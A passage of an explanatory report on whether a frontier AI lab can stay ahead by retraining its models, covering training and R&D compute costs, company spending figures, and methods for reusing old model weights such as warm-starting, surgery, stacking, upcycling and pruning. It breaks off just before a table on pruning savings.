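# Whether a Leading AI Lab Can Stay Ahead by Retraining Its Models

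## The claim and the terms it uses

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability at the time. The companies and company divisions that train them are called labs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Labs replace their models every few months to two years, and each major replacement has usually cost more than the last. Some observers conclude that early leads cannot last, because the old model loses its value, the leader has to pay for a new one, and followers can match it for less.

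Others expect the leading labs to stay ahead. In 2023 Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". AIwire (2023) quoted the line from a pitch deck that TechCrunch had obtained. Judging between these views requires knowing how a lab makes a model and what its lead consists of.

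### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights. Before training begins, staff and contractors collect, clean and filter a very large body of text, images and other data. The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict this data and an algorithm corrects the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the weights start out random, the lab is training from scratch. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a usable product.

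Post-training is all later training of the base model. Engineers may train it further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, or a program can if the task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics and coding. Labs usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then build a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and filters.

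Inference is running the finished model after release to answer users or do work. It does not change the weights, so use alone neither wears out nor improves a model, though labs can still update it with more post-training. In this report, a generation is a family of models built on one new base model, so a release that only adds post-training belongs to the same generation as its predecessor. A release with a new version number may therefore involve much less new spending than one would expect.

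Pretraining matters to whether a lab can keep its lead because of how much computing, or "compute", it takes. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A model with more weights can store more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to find, but the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs, though it adds that since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

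*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study, attributed 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold over the period of the data. Company-specific effects explained 14–18% of differences across models generally. Among smaller models, some developers needed as little as 1/61 of the compute that others used. The study scored models on a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Still, if compute largely determines rank, the lead can go to whichever lab uses the most compute in the current round. Company-specific know-how is a better candidate for a lasting advantage.

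Know-how, in the form of better algorithms, data and training techniques, also lets a lab reach the same capability with less compute. *AI software progress*, a running series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls this algorithmic progress. A leader can use such methods to extend its lead, but once they spread, a follower can use them to reach the leader's earlier capability with less compute.

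### Three things people call a lead

A lab has a capability lead if its best model performs better today than anyone else's. It has a time lead if the next lab will need some months to match that model, a delay called the follower's lag. It has a commercial lead if it has more customers or revenue than any other lab.

How much time a capability lead represents depends on how fast the follower improves. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, placed several hundred models on one scale built from many benchmarks and found that the best available model improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. A follower half a standard deviation behind and improving at that pace would reach the leader's current level in about six months. If it improved twice as fast, it would take about three months.

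Which lab leads in capability depends on the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering.

The commercial picture in 2026 was different again, with no rival close to ChatGPT. In June, Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gave figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower of 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Claude. ChatGPT's market share had just fallen below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). By November OpenAI was counting 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview-based newsletter report.

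Yet Anthropic, with less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users in the June figures, had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses by the spring. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) credits a coding tool that went viral. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $16.956 billion, according to the stock-market filing cited in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Axios also describes a period after the autumn of 2025 when Google's Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's. Google gained users during that period but remained far short of ChatGPT's total. A lab can therefore lead in capability or business revenue without having the most users. It could even be months ahead in capability with no customers at all, if it kept its best model for internal use.

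### The reset argument

The financial version of the argument is the familiar one. In the summary by the blogger thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, a lab has to spend all the revenue from one model on training the next, and if it stops, competitors catch up and undercut it on price. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, call this an "upgrade treadmill". A claim about rank needs a little more than a claim about profit, and it comes down to four premises:

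1. Each generation needs a costly new training run.
2. The lab cannot cheaply improve its old model to the new standard instead.
3. Followers can match a capability the leader has already shown, and for less than the leader paid.
4. Little else that the leader gained by being ahead carries over to the next generation.

If all four hold, labs contest their rank anew each time. Call that outcome a reset.

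Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the leader's competitors have to pay too. A recurring cost that falls equally on every lab does not change their order, and it may protect the leader by reducing the number of competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) starts from the ordinary economic expectation that the first firms in a market are hard to dislodge when large scale brings large savings. It adds that the strength of this advantage depends on how fast the technology and the market change. The study judged that only an incumbent investing heavily in products, marketing and distribution would keep its advantage.

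The evidence that the old model loses its value is strong, at least among buyers who can easily switch. Zhang and colleagues followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from rival firms. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. They also don't show whether a model's maker could have improved the old version instead of replacing it. On that question, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to doubt the second premise, since it describes repeated fine-tuning as a way for capabilities to accumulate without another full pretraining run.

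A cost that all labs share becomes a disadvantage for the leader when followers can imitate its work cheaply. A follower can copy methods or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Both mainly help a lab catch up. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best one available. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method makes both labs three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. To take the lead, a follower that has caught up must then outspend the leader or find something better.

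Much of the dispute depends on the fourth premise. Besides a model to sell, research and training give a lab data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained bases. Zhang and colleagues treat these as a separate asset. They estimate from how quickly capability leads close that it loses 0.5 to 0.7 log points of value a year, or roughly 40–50%. That is faster than ordinary research spending loses value, but far slower than an individual model version does. A lab may also keep its customers. Narayanan and Kapur regard frontier models as close to interchangeable, with minimal switching costs, but argue that the products built on them are not. On their account, a lab could lose its capability lead and keep a good part of its business.

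The financial argument has also weakened. Thomaaaskirk no longer thinks that training costs must consume all revenue, because Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with revenue growing faster than all its costs. This bears on whether a leading lab can afford another round of training, but it doesn't show that the lab will still lead afterward.

### Carry-over

Carry-over is the share of a lead in one generation that survives into the next. A one-line formula, with *c* for carry-over, keeps it apart from whatever happens afresh:

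next lead = *c* × present lead + whatever the new round adds

Suppose a lab is six months ahead and the new round adds nothing for either side. With *c* = 0 the lead is gone in the next generation. With *c* = 0.5 it shrinks to three months, and with *c* = 1.2 it grows to 7.2. The differences compound:

| Carry-over | Lead now | Next generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
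| *c* = 0 | 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* = 0.5 | 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| *c* = 1.2 | 6 months | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 |

These are illustrative numbers, not estimates. The top row shows a reset, and the bottom row shows the scenario in Anthropic's pitch deck, in which being ahead helps a lab get further ahead.

The last term in the formula covers effects that don't depend on which lab led before, such as a research bet that succeeded or a parent company willing to pay for a very large training run out of other earnings. This term can be negative, so a rival that gains eight months in the new round overtakes a lab that was six months ahead, even if *c* = 1.2. Revenue is harder to classify, but it belongs in *c* if a lab can afford its next run only because its lead brought in customers.

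The formula also shows why a string of wins proves little. A lab with *c* = 0 that gains six months in every round stays six months ahead forever, and so does a lab with *c* = 0.5 that gains three. The two look the same from outside, but only the second keeps any of its lead from one round to the next.

This problem arises immediately in real data. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 occasions between March 2024 and October 2026 when a developer's own release lifted it relative to the average of the five leaders. The lift was 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 (about two thirds of the original) after six months and 0.20 (about two fifths) after twelve. But developers' overall positions hardly converged. The coefficient linking a position to the one six months later was 1.05, where 1 would mean no narrowing on average. The gains from single releases may fade while lasting differences in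 budget and talent keep renewing the lead, or something may carry over that the release-by-release measure misses. The estimated rate of fading also has a wide margin of error, and six months is not the same as a generation.

A better test would compare labs that start a generation of models with similar compute and knowledge. If the reset argument is right, the lab that led the previous generation should come first no more often than the others, and its lead should not have brought it noticeably more money or know-how. Followers should also keep matching new capabilities soon after they appear and at lower cost, and old base models should fall behind however much post-training they receive.

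The argument would be wrong if a lab could stay ahead by cheaply improving an existing base model, or if followers came to need as much compute as the leader had used. It would also be wrong if past leaders kept beating rivals with equal budgets, or if being ahead regularly brought in the money for the larger budget that won the next round. If followers' lags grew from one generation to the next and outside money didn't explain the growth, that would suggest a carry-over above one.

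## What a frontier model costs and which costs recur

The first premise of the reset argument is that each generation needs a costly new training run. The cost depends on what one counts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy. Neither figure includes the researchers' pay, and the $40 million figure also leaves out experiments. The lab must pay some of these costs in full again for the next model, while others leave it with equipment or knowledge it can reuse.

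### The price of a single run

The final training run is the one that produces the released model, as distinct from the experiments before it. A lab that rents its chips pays by the hour, so the run costs the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

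Peak chip speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the rating of Nvidia's H800. At 30% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 468 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $0.94 billion. The run would take 195 days on 100,000 chips and about 98 days on 200,000. Adding chips shortens the run without changing its cost, at least until the difficulty of coordinating them lowers utilisation.

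The next table changes one input at a time. The alternative values for utilisation, price and chip speed are ones Denain and Wu use in their estimates.

| Input changed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| None | $0.94 billion |
| FLOP doubled to 10²⁷ | $1.87 billion |
| Utilisation of 15% | $1.87 billion |
| Utilisation of 35% | $0.80 billion |
| Price of $1.50 per chip-hour | $0.70 billion |
| Price of $3.00 per chip-hour | $1.40 billion |
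| Less precise arithmetic, at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | $0.61 billion |

The estimated cost ranges from $0.6 billion, with the best utilisation and the lowest price, to $2.8 billion, with the worst utilisation and the highest price. The same model could cost one lab almost five times what it costs another. Even an outsider who knows the exact FLOP count faces most of that uncertainty, because labs seldom publish their utilisation or the prices they pay.

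Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because the model has to generate many answers to learn from, and generating them uses less of the chips' capacity. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the right figure is evidently uncertain. At 10%, each operation costs three times as much as at 30%. If a tenth of the FLOP in the example went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total cost would rise to $1.12 billion, a quarter of it for reinforcement learning. A release that only adds post-training can therefore cost a good deal more than its FLOP count suggests.

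### What a chip-hour pays for

The hourly price of a rented chip covers the chip, its server, the network linking the servers, electricity and the supplier's margin. Cottier and colleagues separated most of these components. They selected 41 models, released no later than 2023, that were among the ten largest by training compute when released, and estimated their costs in three ways.

The first method starts from the purchase price of the hardware and lowers the value of existing chips by about 28% a year, because better ones keep arriving. The cost of a run is the value its hardware lost during training plus the electricity. On this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). On average, chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy about a tenth.

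The second method multiplies chip-hours by the rental prices that cloud companies advertised. Its estimates were about twice as high, which is probably too high for labs that own their chips or negotiate private rates. But it showed costs growing at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Because the two methods agree on growth, the trend is more trustworthy than any single cost figure. The study projected that if the trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

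The study also estimated the full development cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and research staff pay. Staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares, and without them the staff portion falls to 19–33%. Energy matters more as a physical limit than as an expense. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, puts Gemini Ultra's power demand at 35 megawatts.

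More recent figures also show labs spending more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. At MiniMax, compute for research and development made up 45% of all expenses in the first three quarters of 2025, and staff made up 15%. At Z.ai, the shares were 59% and 23% in the first half of that year. These percentages are only loosely comparable with the older study's because they cover all company spending, not just the development of one model.

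Data is the hardest item to price, and Cottier and colleagues have no separate category for it. Part of its cost is the pay of the people who collect and clean it, and part is computing, because labs now use existing models to write synthetic training data. Licences and outside contractors are additional costs, so an estimate that includes only hardware, energy and staff is somewhat too low.

At 2026 equipment prices, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Such a data centre draws almost thirty times the power of Gemini Ultra's run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear, which seems to be a broader category than servers, at around 80% of a data centre's cost. Memory is now the main expense within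 the chips, and its share of component costs has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

Most of the cost of a chip-hour therefore pays for equipment that outlasts the run. A cluster that loses 28% of its value a year is still worth about half its original price after two years. But that covers little of the cost of the next cluster, because labs have kept building bigger ones. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of buying the hardware for a frontier run grew 2.5-fold a year, or about sixfold in two years. If both trends held, a two-year-old cluster would be worth only about 8% of the price of its successor. Chips may hold their value better in a shortage, but the share would still be small.

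A lab that rents its hardware keeps none of the value left in it after a training run. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, by Tully's account, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Suppliers owned almost all of the hardware it used. But Anthropic has begun to equip data centres of its own, which other companies will run, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

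### The search before the run

To work out what should go into a final training run, researchers try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger scales, generate synthetic data and sometimes train whole models that the lab never releases. R&D compute is the compute used for all of this work and for the final runs.

Labs rarely disclose how they divide their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu got partial information when MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported their totals. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu then listed each company's model releases in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model some months before it comes out. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars with the formula above. To account for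 uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, price and, where a company had not disclosed enough, the FLOP.

The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which put the company's 2024 spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion. It attributed only about $500 million of that to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

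Final training runs made up a minority of spending at all three companies: 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The two smaller companies each spent roughly $30 million on final runs, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent, so the low share does not seem to depend on company size.

The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, its share drops to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%. That overcorrects, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's reported spending mostly covers computing services bought from other companies. Counting the hardware it owns would raise the total and lower its share.

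These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between tests leave hardware idle. If experiments reached half the utilisation of the final run, a final run with 10% of the spending would perform about 18% of the operations. This difference affects estimates of a lab's total computing based on the size of its best model, but it doesn't change the financial result. OpenAI's final runs would need to have cost five times the estimate to make up about half of its spending on R&D compute.

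The finding is hard to reconcile with the older study by Cottier and colleagues, which assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. OpenAI's share in 2024 implies a factor of about ten, Z.ai's about eight and MiniMax's more than four. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu count a company's whole research programme, including work that serves later models or leads nowhere, whereas Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the work on one model.

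The factor may also depend on the kind of project. Cottier and colleagues based theirs partly on OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. A team that follows a known design has less to find out, so the lower factor may be closer to the cost of following and the higher one to the cost of leading. If so, labs behind the frontier should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and three companies with such wide margins are too few to settle the question.

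### Anthropic's growing compute bill

Company accounts give a more current view of the total. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

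Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose especially steeply in 2026. Sacra reports $18.808 billion in the first nine months, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. The expense rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.863 billion in the third. Some of that increase reflects higher prices, so the amount of computing Anthropic used must have grown more slowly than its bill. The third-quarter figure includes $5 billion of short-term computing capacity that cost much more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

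These totals include inference, so they aren't the cost of developing models alone. Anthropic's stock-market filing only partly separates the two. Its compute expense covers both, but the accounts also list the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers, separately from research and development. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the cost of revenue was $2.4 billion and research and development came to $9.7 billion. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute expense for those six months, so it probably also includes salaries and other research costs.

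Even if the entire cost of revenue was computing, about $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion compute expense fell outside it. Most of that was presumably development, although it could include some inference, such as for users who pay nothing. Spending on development also seems to be growing faster than spending on serving customers. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025, while total compute expense more than quadrupled over the first nine months.

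For 2025, Epoch AI's breakdown assigns $4.1 billion to R&D compute and $2.7 billion to inference, a split of about 60 to 40. It relies on press reports of projections that Anthropic made near the end of the year. The filing provides a check on the total. Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $2 billion, and Tully puts the ratio of revenue to compute expense for that quarter at 0.69, which implies compute expense of about $3 billion. Adding the $4.381 billion from the first nine months gives about $7.3 billion for the year. That is reasonably close to Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion, but it doesn't confirm the split between R&D and inference.

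Anthropic may have spent between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion on final runs over half a year in 2026. This rough estimate assumes that all of the $6.5 billion was R&D compute and that final runs took between 10% and 23% of it, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. The money could have paid for one very large run or several smaller ones. The range includes both the worked example and the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues projected for the largest run by 2027. The estimate indicates only the scale of the spending, because the shares come from other companies in earlier years.

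### Which costs come back

A lab that starts on a new base model has to pay for some things again but can reuse others from the last round. The table shows which of the main costs recur.

| Cost | At the next generation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for the final run | Paid again | A new base model needs its own training, usually a larger run than the last |
| Energy | Paid again | Each run and experiment uses it up |
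| Chip time for experiments | Paid again | New ideas and larger scales need new tests |
| Staff | Paid again | Salaries continue, though experienced teams may work faster |
| Chips, servers and networking | Partly reusable | Owned hardware survives but loses value, and rented hardware goes back to the supplier |
| Training software | Partly reusable | Engineers adapt it to new chips and model designs |
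| Data | Partly reusable | Old collections remain useful, but new models need additional and often better data |
| Knowledge of what works | Lasting | Results of past experiments need no repetition while they still apply |

Software can be a considerable asset, and a lab keeps it when a new model replaces an old one. Anthropic, for example, runs its work on several incompatible kinds of chip from different suppliers, and its filing describes a program that assigns each job to suitable hardware. According to Forlini, the company says the program took "years of significant investment" to build.

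Knowledge lasts longest, but findings still go out of date, and quickly if Zhang and colleagues' estimate for research assets is right. Even knowledge that is still current stops helping the leader stay ahead once competitors have it too.

Because the final run uses a small share of R&D compute, a lab's total costs could depend heavily on whether it has access to the results of the search for methods. In the worked example, the run costs $0.94 billion. If it took the same share of R&D compute as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the whole programme would cost about $9.8 billion. A lab that already knew which methods to use might spend only 1.2 to 4 times the cost of the run, the range from the older study, or $1.1 billion to $3.7 billion. The comparison is only illustrative, since part of the larger sum pays for research on other models, and a lab can't learn everything it needs from someone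 else's success.

Because the final training run is cheap, the leader can afford a failed one, and most of its R&D budget goes into work that may help with the next model. But development hasn't become cheaper overall. Anthropic's spending outside customer service in the first half of 2026 was already well above Epoch AI's estimate of its R&D compute for all of 2025. The leader has to keep looking for undiscovered improvements, and each larger model brings problems that couldn't be resolved by testing smaller ones.

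A follower that can learn what the leader found spends less, because it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It still has to pay for the final run and some testing, and the saving ends when it tries to move ahead of the leader. The first premise therefore holds for the cost of a generation as a whole, but the final run is the smaller part of that cost. How much the leader loses at each replacement depends more on how long its research results stay useful and secret than on the cost of the final run.

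## Why labs train new base models, and how often they do

A lab pays for another pretraining run only when it replaces its base model. It could instead continue training the old weights, and labs do this more often than the reset argument implies. But they still repeatedly train new base models, partly because old weights are awkward to reuse and partly because reusing them often saves little.

### Why the old weights make a poor start

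Size is the most basic obstacle to reusing an old model's weights in a larger one. The weights between two layers form a grid, with one number for each pair of units. A grid joining 8,000 units to 8,000 others holds 64 million weights. If the lab widens both layers to 12,000 units, the grid needs 144 million, and the old model has no values for the other 80 million. Training also tuned the old weights to work with one another, so they may work badly once the lab adds new ones.

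A change of design makes old weights harder to reuse even when the sizes match. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model, runs its input through the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without extra weights. Weights from an ordinary 22-layer model could fit, but those layers were never trained to process their own output. Nanbeige's developers pretrained the model from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, according to Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about model designs.

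A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The model has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a lab adopts a new tokenizer, perhaps because it splits program code into fewer pieces, many of those weights no longer correspond to any token.

The mixture of data changes too. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, describes a partial remedy in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, developers put extra weight on high-quality data such as Wikipedia and code. This shifts the mixture late in training, but the lab can't recover the compute it already used on worse data.

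Another difficulty is the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. Labs usually start a training run with a high rate and lower it as the run proceeds so that the weights settle. If they later train the old model on new material at the low rate, it learns slowly, but raising the rate again can damage what it has already learned.

Better methods also save more compute when a lab uses them from the start of training. Suppose a new run uses ten times the compute of the old one, and better methods make each operation three times as productive. Reproducing the old model would now take a third of its original compute, or about 3% of the new run's. Starting from the old weights could hardly save more than that, even if they transferred perfectly. If the two runs were the same size, the limit on savings would be a third of the new run's compute.

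Reusing old weights helps a lab most when it isn't scaling up training compute. OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that pace, reusing the old weights could save at most about 1% of the new run's compute, and less if training methods had improved.

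### Warm-starting

Starting from old weights can leave a network worse off than starting from random ones, even when the size, design and tokenizer stay the same. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained some image classifiers on half of a set of labelled pictures until they stopped improving, then continued on the full set, which is called a warm start. They trained others on the full set from random weights. In the paper's main example, both kinds of network fitted the training pictures perfectly, but the warm-started one did worse on pictures it hadn't seen.

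The table gives an 18-layer network's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN contains house numbers. SGD and Adam are two common rules for correcting weights.

| Picture set | Rule | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 18.2% | 15.5% |
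| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN | SGD | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| SVHN | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than six percentage points. In another experiment, the pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, and the gap widened as more came in. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to do damage.

Ash and Adams then looked for settings that would close the gap. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures used for each correction) worked, but those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights were also very different from their starting weights. The networks had apparently caught up by forgetting what they learned in the first round, which defeats the purpose of a warm start.

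Ash and Adams got better results with a simpler remedy, which was to multiply every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise before each new round of training. In an ordinary warm start, unfamiliar pictures produce much larger corrections than familiar ones. Shrinking the weights brings the corrections closer in size while keeping most of what the network has learned. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes this "shrink and perturb" method as an improvement on retraining from scratch when data arrive in stages. Its own experiments used fixed datasets and kept 40% of each old weight.

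These results apply only loosely to language models. The image networks trained on small datasets many times over, until they fitted the data perfectly, whereas a large language model sees most of its pretraining data only once or a few times. Ash and Adams point out that their findings don't contradict the success of pretraining a network and then adapting it to a task with little data. All post-training is a warm start in this sense, and it plainly works. But the experiments show that starting from old weights can reduce accuracy as well as save time, so a lab can't assume that further training will make an old base as good as a new one.

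### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

OpenAI made a much larger comparison with a system that played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained one agent, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. During those ten months, OpenAI changed the network, the training process and the parts of the game the agent could handle, and the game's publisher kept releasing new versions. One of these changes came eight days before OpenAI Five was due to play the world champions.

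Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the OpenAI Five team developed a method it called surgery. Each time, the team built a new network that could differ in size from the old one but, wherever possible, chose each action with the same probability in the same situation. For example, a new input can start with connections of zero strength, so it has no effect until training adjusts them. The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries, roughly one every two weeks. OpenAI Five beat the champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

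Berner and colleagues then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final versions of the game environment, the network design and the rest of the system.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights, then more than twenty surgeries | Random weights, no surgery |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Approximate FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
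| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Rerun needed about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and was still improving when the team stopped training it. OpenAI Five, which had gone through surgery, had levelled off at a lower skill level.

Rerun started with new weights but kept the game environment, code, network design, reward scheme and settings that the team had worked out over ten months. Berner and colleagues stress that they could not have trained Rerun without those lessons. The team learned them while training the first agent, so Rerun shows how much compute the result took once they were known. A rival with the same code and lessons could presumably have trained its own Rerun with the same 150 petaflop/s-days.

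Surgery still made sense while the team was learning. Twenty restarts, each using as much compute as Rerun, would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting would have stretched the project from ten months to forty, though they say they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. The estimate assumes that each restart takes two months, but by the dates they give, Rerun took 25 days (18 May to 12 June 2019). At that pace, the total would be about 16 months.

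The comparison doesn't isolate the harm from old weights, because OpenAI Five also spent compute on superseded versions of the game and on settings that turned out badly. It was also a small system by current standards, with about 159 million weights, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 7,500 times as much compute. The lesson about method probably applies more widely than the five-to-one ratio. Developers gain from continuing with an existing model while they are still changing the design, but may do better to start again once it has settled.

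### Ways to reuse old weights

Researchers have found several ways to reuse part of an earlier model. One is layer stacking, which *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) examines for language-model pretraining. Developers train a shallow model, stack copies of its layers to make a deeper one, and continue training. This saves compute early in training, because a model with a quarter of the layers needs roughly a quarter as much per step. But the copies fit only if the deeper model keeps the same width and tokenizer. Stacking is therefore better suited to saving compute in a run that a lab has planned this way than to reusing last year's flagship model.

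Another method, sparse upcycling, turns an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model has several parallel versions of some layers, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Developers copy the old layer into every expert and train the copies until they specialise. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) used about half as much compute for this further training as the original model's pretraining had used. The resulting models outperformed both the dense originals and mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch with as much compute as the dense model had used.

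Converting a good dense model into a mixture-of-experts model of about the same scale saves a lab at least half the compute. However, a lab can make this conversion only once, and many of the largest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) already use the mixture-of-experts design.

Pruning works in the opposite direction. Developers remove the least useful parts of a large model and then use distillation, with the large model as teacher, to restore the smaller one's accuracy. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) applies this to Nemotron-4, a family with 15, 8 and 4 billion weights. Each smaller model needed only a fortieth of the usual training tokens. In units of 10¹⁷ FLOP per training step, the saving for the whole family works out as follows:

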